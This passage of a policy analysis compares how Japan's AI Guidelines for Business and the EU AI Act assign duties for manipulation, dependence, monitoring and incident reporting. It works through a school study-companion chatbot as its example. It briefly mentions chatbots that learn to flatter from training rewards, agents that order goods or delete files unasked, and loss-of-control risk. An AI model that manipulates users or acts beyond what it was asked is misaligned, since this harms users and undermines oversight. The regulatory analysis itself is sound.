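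The ministries explain that a dash means each actor should carry out the common principle in that row "rather than doing nothing". All three actors therefore have a duty to avoid manipulation, and there is a good case for this. A developer can introduce manipulation through training that rewards flattery, a provider through instructions to keep people talking, and a business user by setting up a sales assistant to press customers into buying. If the ministries had assigned the problem to providers alone, developers and business users could have said it wasn't their job. Each firm can also obey a rule against deliberate manipulation without help from the others, so there is no need to divide the work.

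Finding unintended manipulation takes different work. Someone has to study conversations or survey users, decide what counts as harm, and get the model or product changed. The ministries ask all three firms to pay attention, but they don't assign this work to any one of them, which may leave no particular firm responsible in practice.

The fairness principle also applies to everyone, but in Parts 3 to 5 the ministries divided the work of addressing bias by role. They did not do this for manipulation. Providers regularly check for bias in the model's inputs, outputs and reasons, and where necessary encourage the developer to re-evaluate the model. Business users watch for bias in their prompts and take responsibility for deciding whether to use the output.

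Manipulation is also missing elsewhere. Under accountability, the ministries give examples of what firms should explain to stakeholders about each principle. The examples for the human-centric principle cover disinformation, diversity and inclusion, user support and sustainability, but not human dignity or manipulation. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), a set of slides, also omits manipulation from its summary of the principle, so a manager who worked from the slides might never learn of the duty.

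Dependence is better covered. The ministries' *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), Japanese slides on the revision, matches examples of risks to the principles and duties that address them. It links "excessive dependence" to the part on manipulation and to safety, where every actor has specific duties. This is a fair reading, since developers and providers are meant to protect people's minds as well as their lives, bodies and property. The revision also names psychological dependence in the appendix on risks.

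The safety duties consist mostly of performance requirements, guardrails against improper output, and use according to instructions. A provider could meet all of them without finding out whether any of its users had become dependent. The list of risks in the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) has no entry for manipulation.

The appendix gives each actor a section on applying the common principles, so a firm may find more help there than in the table. But the ministries use the main part to set out what firms should do and the appendix to suggest how. As worded, the duty falls on everyone, so every firm has a reason not to manipulate people, but none has the specific job of looking for manipulation. If Kozuka is right about negligence, a firm could show a court that it had completed every item on its own list, leaving the injured person only the general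 principle to rely on.

### Handoffs and the risk chain

After development, much of the developer's work is telling other firms about the system. The ministries ask it to pass on the scope within which others can use the AI safely, foreseeable risks, the causes of failures, and the details of updates. It should also warn providers that accuracy or output quality may change significantly once the system is in use, which can create risks. The provider should stay within the developer's scope and set one for the business user.

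The provider should also examine how its customers' circumstances differ from those the developer expected. This is one of the most useful provisions in the Guidelines, because the developer often can't know the customers' actual circumstances, and the provider checks them while it can still change the product.

An expected scope of use, like the documentation controls in ISO/IEC 42001, does little against harms that come from normal use, such as dependence. The warning about changes is similarly weak because it concerns accuracy and quality, and users may well rate a more flattering chatbot as better.

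Less information goes back to the developer. Business users and providers should tell upstream firms what they need explained, and providers should share information about incidents "within reasonable extent". A provider may also urge the developer to re-evaluate a biased model, but Part 3 places no duty on the developer to act on the request.

For the rest, under the accountability principle, the parties should make clear who takes which responsibility, through contracts or "social promises (voluntary commitments)". The ministries include non-business users among these parties, although a consumer usually just accepts the terms of service. The outline of the appendix distinguishes contracts for using a general-purpose AI service, for customising a system and for developing a new one, each with its own points to negotiate. Bargaining power also matters, since one of many thousands of subscribers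 to a general-purpose service can hardly insist on access to its logs.

The ministries also want firms to cooperate with the "risk chain" in mind. Their list of definitions doesn't include the term, but they pair it with the value chain, the series of firms that turn data and models into a service. The risk chain is evidently the path a risk takes along that series. For example, a developer might train a model on skewed employment records, a provider might build the model into a recruitment tool, and an employer might use the tool to reject applicants. Each firm would see only its own part. The ministries ask firms to clarify the chain, including how data moves along it, and to manage risks in ways suited to development, provision and use.

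The risk chain is a valuable addition to the lists of duties because it traces a possible harm through all the firms involved, whereas each list sets out what one firm should do. A team that traced excessive dependence this way would soon notice that nobody was measuring it.

Tracing the chain may be difficult, though. At the March meeting, a panel member named Sakuma described a survey of companies in the AI Governance Association, a Japanese business group. Of the 115 companies approached, 47 gave valid answers, and about nine in ten of those could not tell whether their outside partners used AI. The sample is small, and these companies were interested enough in AI governance to join an association for it, so others may well know less.

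### Agile governance

A fixed list of duties for each stage goes out of date when the product or its surroundings change. The ministries' answer is agile governance, in which a firm keeps revising its goals and methods instead of holding to rules it set at the start. The ministries describe it as a cycle:

1. The firm analyses the system's benefits and risks over the whole lifecycle, along with how far society accepts it.
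2. It decides whether to go ahead and, if so, sets goals for governing the AI.
3. It designs a management system to meet those goals and puts it into operation, keeping outside stakeholders informed.
4. It monitors whether the management system works, and improves it.
5. Once the AI is in use, it repeats the analysis as outside conditions change and revises the goals if necessary.

The cycle resembles the plan-do-check-act routine of ISO/IEC 42001, but the ministries put more emphasis on reconsidering the goals. They also want the same cycle to run outside companies, in regulation, infrastructure, markets and social norms. They treat the guidelines the same way, as a "living document", and revised them in March 2025 and March 2026.

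This suits emergent behaviour, because a firm can find a risk in its second year that it missed in its first. The appendix also encourages firms to consider the opinions of outside stakeholders, who may notice a harm before the firm does.

But the cycle shares two limits with ISO/IEC 42001. The monitoring in the fourth step covers the management system, not the product, and each firm decides when to repeat its analysis. The ministries encourage cooperation between firms, but the main text sets no point at which the developer must include the provider's findings in its next analysis.

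### Agents, post-training and shifting roles

The most visible addition in version 1.2 is the AI agent, which the ministries define as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. An agent's mistakes can do more direct damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. Kitahama, citing the appendix, notes that an agent might order goods or delete files without being asked.

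The slides on the revision list new advice for each actor. Providers should have people make some of the decisions, and restrict the agent's permissions and the tools it can use. Business users should regularly check the record of what the agent did. The slides warn developers that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are only plausible and do not explain its internal logic. An auditor who relied on those reasons could approve a faulty agent.

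The ministries also clarified the boundary between developers and providers. Developers are now expressly responsible for post-training, meaning any training after the first, even when it takes place after release. This includes fine-tuning and alignment, which adjusts a model to human intentions and values. Providers contribute to alignment through guardrails and carefully designed instructions to the model. They are also responsible for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers.

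The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from another Japanese law firm, points out that a company that fine-tunes a model and then offers it as a service therefore counts as both developer and provider. Such a company takes on the duties in both Part 3 and Part 4, even if another company did nearly all the training.

The text now states that roles may shift as firms combine AI products in different ways, and it calls for everyone along the value chain to work together on quality. At the March meeting, panel member Nakagawa gave the example of companies that don't fully trust their provider and have begun to build their own retrieval systems. Such a company started as a business user but has taken over some of the provider's work, perhaps without noticing that a second list of duties now applies to it.

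Responsibility for harm done by agents remains unsettled. Nakagawa told the March meeting that the question differs between companies' agents and those that act for individuals, and that it was time to start work on it. Ochiai, another member, suggested that future versions of the guidelines draw on the economy ministry's draft handbook on civil liability for AI.

Kozuka's more immediate concern was that the part of the Guidelines for business users is comparatively short, even though more and more of them will be companies with no particular knowledge of AI. Their executives, legal departments and ordinary staff all need different advice. Fujimoto, an official at the communications ministry, agreed that some of the information for business users was missing or vague, and called expanding it an important task for later revisions.

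## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, unlike Japan's voluntary Guidelines, and the worst breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act grew out of EU product-safety law, which requires the maker of a lift or a medical device to show that the product is safe before selling it and to monitor it afterwards.

A firm's duties under the Act depend on its role and the system's risk class. The Act has no list of lifecycle stages like NIST's, so the stages follow from these two factors. The main division between stages is when a provider places a system on the EU market or puts it into service. A provider of a high-risk system has duties both before and after that point, while most of a deployer's duties come after it. Article 2(8) excludes most testing before release from the Act.

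The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so firms are still preparing for many of the rules.

### Four risk classes

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide AI systems into four classes.

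| Class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A system that scores people's social behaviour and penalises them in unrelated settings | Article 5 bans it |
| High risk | A tool that ranks job applicants | Provider and deployer have detailed duties |
| Transparency risk | A customer-service chatbot | Article 50 requires disclosure |
| Minimal or no risk | A spam filter | Voluntary codes of conduct only |

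The classes can overlap. A high-risk system that talks to people must also disclose that it is AI.

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. Or its purpose may be a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

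A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A chatbot sold for companionship and one sold for deciding benefit claims may run on the same model, but only the second is high-risk. Classifying by purpose makes sense for harms that come with a particular use, such as unfair rejection of a claim, but works less well for harms like emotional dependence, which users can develop on a product whose stated purpose is harmless.

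General-purpose models have separate rules, because a model can end up in products of every class.

### The provider of a high-risk system

The provider, usually the product builder, has most of the duties. Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, lists them, starting with compliance with the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover most of the lifecycle.

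- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life.
- Article 10 sets quality standards for training, validation and test data, including checks for bias.
- Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use that tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is and which risks are foreseeable.
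- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, resist automation bias and stop it.
- Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, with written procedures and named responsibilities for all of this. The system resembles the one in ISO/IEC 42001, but the law rather than the firm sets its minimum content. The 2026 amendment lets smaller firms meet parts of the requirement in a simpler way.

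Article 9 is the most important of these for emergent behaviour. It requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and to test the system before release against metrics chosen in advance. The provider must then add any risks that appear in data from real use and adopt measures against them. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a harm that arises mostly from a deployer's habits may fall outside it.

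Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before release to check that the system meets the requirements. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, called a notified body, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that result from a system's continued learning do not count if they stay within limits the provider set in advance. A shift in how people use the system does not count either, even if it produces behaviour that did not appear in testing.

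Post-market monitoring is meant to find such behaviour. Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, some of which may come from deployers. The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's amending regulation replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Recruitment tools and triage systems do need different plans, but a provider that designs its own plan can also choose not to measure effects that would reflect badly on it.

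Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. These categories suit events with a specific date better than harms that build up over months, which have no obvious moment at which the 15 days begin.

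### The deployer's duty to monitor and report

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so it may have none to keep when the provider hosts the system.

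The deployer must also monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider for its post-market monitoring. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duties in Article 73.

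This is a stronger return channel than any in the voluntary frameworks. A hospital that notices a triage tool underrating chest pain in women has to report the problem and can't just switch suppliers. But the deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it may miss problems the provider left out of those instructions, such as staff losing the habit of checking the tool's answers. The ISO/IEC 42001 controls on use have the same limitation.

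Articles 26 and 72 also do not require the provider of an AI system to pass what it learns about a fault to the developer of the underlying model, even when only the developer can fix it.

### The provider of a general-purpose model

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the results of its evaluations. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

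A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could spread through the value chain and affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. A separate compute threshold helps to decide when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider itself.

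Under these duties, a model developer remains responsible for some harms after release, though these are harms at the scale of a society. Article 53 mostly requires developers to give information to the companies that build on their models. Under Article 89, a product builder that doesn't receive this information can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The right to complain gives a small firm some leverage it would lack in a contract negotiation.

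### How a firm becomes the provider

A firm can take on a provider's duties without building the system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended text, lists three situations in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way for a company to become a provider under Article 25 is to rebrand an existing system. If a staffing company buys a tool that ranks applicants and sells it under its own name, it becomes the provider. It can agree by contract with the original provider to divide the obligations differently, and rebranding is the only situation in which the article expressly allows this.

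A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system stays high-risk. For example, a hospital might retrain a triage tool to cover patients the original assessment left out.

Repurposing is the easiest to do by accident. An employer that subscribes to a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants turns a system with few obligations into a high-risk one, even if the employer has written only a page of instructions. It then becomes the system's provider and takes on the full set of duties, from risk management to conformity assessment.

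Article 25 also covers AI safety components in products such as lifts. The manufacturer counts as the provider if the AI goes on sale with the product under the manufacturer's name.

#### What the first provider still owes

After any of the three changes, the first provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it remains responsible for the copies it supplies to everyone else. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2026 amendment spells out what this includes, where relevant:

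- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The list goes well beyond NIST's advice to document remaining risks, because it lets the new provider test the system for its new purpose instead of relying on what the seller chose to write down.

However, the first provider doesn't have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. This is fair to a company that never designed its chatbot for recruitment and doesn't want to support every customer who tries it. But an employer that ignores the sentence becomes legally responsible for a system it can't properly examine, and the ban doesn't make job applicants any safer. The exception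 seems to apply only to repurposing, since a system that is already high-risk can't be changed into a high-risk one.

#### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies to high-risk systems built from other firms' parts. The provider and each supplier must have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies, making clear that model developers must sign. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

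This is a better test than the one in ISO/IEC 42001, because the agreement has to enable the provider to meet its obligations. If the provider must monitor accuracy and only the model developer can see when the model changes, an agreement that doesn't cover updates is inadequate.

Suppliers that make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article would require a developer that publishes its model's weights to have a written agreement with every firm that builds the model into a high-risk system, including firms it does not know about. The article does not explain how a developer could do this.

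The European Union's amending regulation also added breaches of both handoff duties, cooperation with a new provider and written agreements, to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The duties still help the provider of the high-risk system obtain what it needs from the model developer, but do not oblige that provider to report back.

Supervision can also change at the handoff. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When unrelated companies make the model and the product, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the product. The regulators, too, then have to exchange information before either can see the whole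 product. If the national authority can't get the model information it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office for help.

### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 contains two bans on manipulation, which apply to both providers and deployers. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or specific social or economic circumstances, whatever the technique. Both bans require that the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and that it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

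The Commission's guidelines explain these tests. They are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

#### Material distortion

Under Article 5(1)(a), a system materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission's guidelines base much of their interpretation on EU consumer law, which has long used a similar test for unfair selling. The impairment must be substantial. Ordinary persuasion, including advertising that appeals openly to emotion, is lawful.

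Because "effect" is enough, the provider need not have intended the distortion. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. The ban can apply if the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous exercise they would not otherwise have attempted. There must still be a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour.

The word "purposefully", however, may narrow the ban. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the guidelines define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence or control behaviour, or that objectively aim to do so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to deceive someone is a clear case of purposeful manipulation. A chatbot that learned to flatter because its training rewarded agreeable answers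 is much harder to classify. It objectively steers people, but its developers can argue that the flattery was incidental and that they took reasonable steps to prevent it.

#### Significant harm

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and whether smaller effects add up. This last factor matters for products that people use every day, because each conversation may do little damage on its own.

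The ban does not cover manipulation without significant harm. The guidelines give another example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort and stress, but the system is unlikely to cause them significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues would count bypassing a person's judgment as a harm in itself, whereas the Act requires a further harm.

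Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a lonely adult to talk to it for five hours a day. To apply Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to identify a manipulative technique and show that it impaired the person's decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b), though a particular user might be covered because of age or disability. Most of the evidence would be in the conversation logs, which the product builder holds. The Act does not require the builder to study them for such evidence.

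#### A newer ban with a different test

The 2026 amendment added bans on AI systems that generate sexual abuse material involving children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to generate such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. A deployer breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

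This rule assigns work to each party and continues to apply after release, since a provider has to respond to what users do. Article 5(1)(a) has no equivalent for manipulation. A similar rule would be harder to write, because an inspector can recognise a prohibited image more easily than an unhealthy attachment. Still, it would let regulators check a provider's records to see whether it looked for foreseeable harms and acted on any it found.

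### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks but does not list them. The list is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright help all providers of general-purpose models show that they comply with Article 53, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those with duties under Article 55. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter.

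CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they write scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise in the real world. They then estimate the risk's likelihood and severity and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They report this to the AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

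This makes manipulation the explicit responsibility of model developers, which neither the NIST framework nor the Japanese guidelines do. But Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition covers an election campaign run by thousands of chatbots, but probably not a million separate users who each grow too attached to the same chatbot, since nobody has targeted them.

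Signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A careful developer could count widespread dependence among these, but that would be its own judgment, and another developer could reasonably leave it out.

After release, signatories to the Code continue to monitor their models through user feedback and other channels, and they tell downstream firms and users how to report serious incidents to them. This partly repairs the missing link between the product builder and the model developer, but the Code cannot require builders to report. The developer's own reporting deadlines range from two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

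Firms that don't sign the Code have to show by other means that they comply with the Act. But signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as legislators confirmed in the 2026 amendment.

### A chatbot that is neither banned nor high-risk

Most chatbots for companionship, conversation or general help fall into the transparency class. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, the provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it, unless this is obvious. The provider must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as AI-generated. The deployer must label deepfakes. It must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

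Deployers must also tell people when they are using emotion recognition on them. The Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The duty covers an AI companion that detects sadness in a user's voice but not one that detects it in typed messages, though the messages may reveal just as much.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that people are told they are talking to AI so that they can make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust what they read. The notice protects someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human adviser, but it does little for someone who has become attached to a companion they know is software. It also comes at the start of the first conversation, before any attachment could form.

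Little else in the Act applies to such a product. Its provider and deployer must support AI literacy among their staff, a duty that the 2026 amendment weakened. Under Article 53, the model's developer must give documentation to the product's builder. The bans in Article 5 still apply.

Under the Act, neither the provider nor the deployer has to run a risk management process, keep logs, monitor the chatbot's effects or report serious incidents. Article 25(4) doesn't require a written agreement between the builder and the model developer. A school or clinic that sees users becoming dependent has no duty to tell the provider, and the provider has no duty to investigate if it hears of it. A national authority can evaluate any AI system it thinks presents a risk, but under the Act it checks the system against the obligations that apply, which are few.

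Other EU laws cover part of the gap. Data protection law limits how the chatbot uses intimate conversations, consumer law forbids unfair selling, and general product-safety rules cover consumer products where more specific rules don't. Product liability law may provide compensation after an injury. None of these laws requires a specific firm to keep measuring how a companion chatbot affects its users. Articles 72 and 26 would come close to requiring this if the product were high-risk.

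One argument for keeping the lighter rules is that the class includes shopping assistants, museum guides and translation tools, and full conformity procedures for all of them would cost a great deal and prevent little harm. Legislators could still require monitoring of products designed for long-term personal relationships without requiring it of the others. At present, the Act has only one heavy set of duties and applies either nearly all of it or almost none to a given product.

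### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply at different times. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a think-tank report from June 2026, described the EU as "still deep in the implementation process". An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin.

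| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure under Article 50; Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generators already on sale before August |
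| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

By early December 2026, the bans, the disclosure rules and the duties for new general-purpose models all apply. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that the amendment did not suspend duties already in force. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, has urged its members to check without delay whether Article 50 covers their systems.

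The postponed duties include those in Articles 9 to 17 and Article 26, and the handoff rules in Article 25. The amendment did not change the date for Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. But these two articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, so in practice these duties are delayed too.

Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. The rules will not apply to a system on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's amending regulation, if a single unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company could therefore release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private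 employers without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not change the design significantly. This gives the company a reason to avoid improvements, including safety improvements.

Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies. Businesses had pressed for a longer delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. Their argument has some merit, because a small firm that must prove its system is "robust" with no agreed way to measure robustness will spend heavily on consultants and may still guess wrong.

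Critics replied that people affected by these systems would suffer the consequences of the institutions' delays. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the amendment, calling the package a historic rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but were concerned about postponing the high-risk duties while AI was developing so quickly.

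The lack of harmonised standards is a stronger reason to delay the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 than to delay the duties to exchange information. Even without such standards, a bank can tell a supplier that its credit-scoring tool has started rejecting sound applicants, and a supplier can disclose the failures it already knows about. Legislators could have introduced the information duties on the original date, at least for systems that plainly fall within Annex III, and the formal assessments later.

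## The four frameworks applied to one product

Firm A trains a general-purpose model, firm B uses it to build a chatbot that acts as a friendly study companion, and school C offers the chatbot to its pupils, some of whom come to depend on it. For each framework, the table below shows who would have to foresee the dependence, who would have to watch for it once pupils use the chatbot, and who would have to act. It assumes that A, B and C all follow the framework in good faith, even where it is voluntary. EU law has two rows because the answers change if the chatbot also grades pupils' work.

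| Framework | Who foresees it, and when | Who watches for it in use | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (voluntary) | Each firm, in Map, usually at planning and design | Whoever runs the monitoring plan, probably B; A has no listed monitoring task | Each firm, within its own organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Each firm, in its impact assessment, which it repeats | Whichever party the firms' own allocation names | Each firm corrects its own faults; B asks A to correct the model |
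| Japan (voluntary) | A, B and C, at every stage | A, B and C, but none in particular | A, B and C, but none in particular |
| EU, chat only | Nobody, for dependence as such | Nobody | Nobody, unless the app breaches a ban |
| EU, chat and grading (from December 2027) | B, before release and throughout the app's life | B; also C, following B's instructions | B corrects and reports; C stops using the app and reports; A helps as agreed |

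Suppose the school (C) introduces the app in September, and by Christmas a maths teacher notices that a dozen pupils open it before they have read the question. Under the NIST framework, C could tell B, and B could look in its logs. But if B had mapped only the risk of wrong answers, it would have no measure of dependence to check. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the outcome depends on the contract. If the contract makes C responsible for monitoring pupils' wellbeing, C has only its teachers' impressions, while B holds the conversations but isn't responsible for checking them.

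Japan's guidelines do better here than one might expect, because a maths teacher can apply their advice on independent thinking right away. That advice addresses the habit of using the chatbot for homework, but it doesn't help the pupil who now prefers the chatbot to friends.

Under EU law, nobody has to act on the teacher's observation if the app only offers chat. If the app also grades, C may have to report the problem and stop using the app.

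No one has a firm duty to tell A in any of the five rows, though A may be the only party able to change how the model behaves.

### The same chat, with and without grades

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reprints the rule that separates the two EU rows, point 3(b) of Annex III. This point covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when a school uses the results to steer pupils' learning.

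The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, describes two products much like the study companion. One is a learning assistant that reports each pupil's grades, strengths and weaknesses at the end of a unit. It is high-risk because the teacher uses the reports in deciding final grades. The other is a learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD. It adapts to each pupil, is designed to keep them "engaged and motivated" and can offer exercises to reduce stress. It is not high-risk, because it is not intended to determine grades or assess learning, even though a pupil is more likely to become attached to it than to the learning assistant.

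If B adds a graded report to the study companion, it takes on risk management, logging and monitoring, and must consider the effects on under-18s. Without the report, B has to do little more than tell pupils that they are talking to AI, even though the pupils have the same conversations.

The rule makes sense for grades because, as the European Commission explains, these systems can shape a person's education and career, and so their livelihood. A wrong grade can keep a pupil off a course. But the harm in this example comes from the chat, which falls under the heavier rules only because the product also grades.

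Even then, B might not have to deal with all of it, because Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those probably include the risk to a pupil who talks to the app until two in the morning. It is less clear that Article 9 covers a pupil who no longer tries a problem alone, since B could call this a poor study habit. A regulator could reply by quoting the European Commission, which says that badly designed systems may violate "the right to education and training".

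B could also sell the grader and the companion as separate systems, so that only the grader is high-risk. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that firms split systems into modules to avoid classification thresholds, though he describes this as a general pattern and does not count cases.

The boundary is still uncertain. A companion that judges a pupil's answer and then picks the next exercise seems to evaluate and steer learning, even without grades, but the European Commission's examples mainly emphasize grades. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, add that marketing counts towards the app's intended purpose. If B presents the app as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding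 grading in the terms of service will not help B if its sales material shows teachers marking essays with the app. If B clearly excludes grading and a teacher marks essays with the app anyway, the school may become the provider under Article 25.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists two bans on manipulation and a ban on emotion recognition in education institutions. All three apply whether or not the app grades pupils, but none requires anyone to check whether they are becoming dependent.

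The Commission could close part of this gap without a new law. Under Article 7, as Eduverse reprints it, the Commission may add a use to Annex III if the system is meant for one of the eight areas already listed and poses at least as much risk as the existing uses. It must consider the age of the people affected, any imbalance of power and any documented harm. A study companion for schools falls within education, so it could qualify, but the Commission would need evidence that dependence is as serious as the harms already on the list. Such evidence will be scarce while no one has a duty to collect it. The same chatbot sold to lonely adults falls outside all eight areas, so the Commission could not add it this way.

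### What the rules ask for at each stage

The study companion is only one product, but two studies have looked at how governance rules in general are distributed across the lifecycle. Batzolis and colleagues grouped their 32 stages into four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They classified each provision in their mapping of the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 as either shaping decisions or producing evidence.

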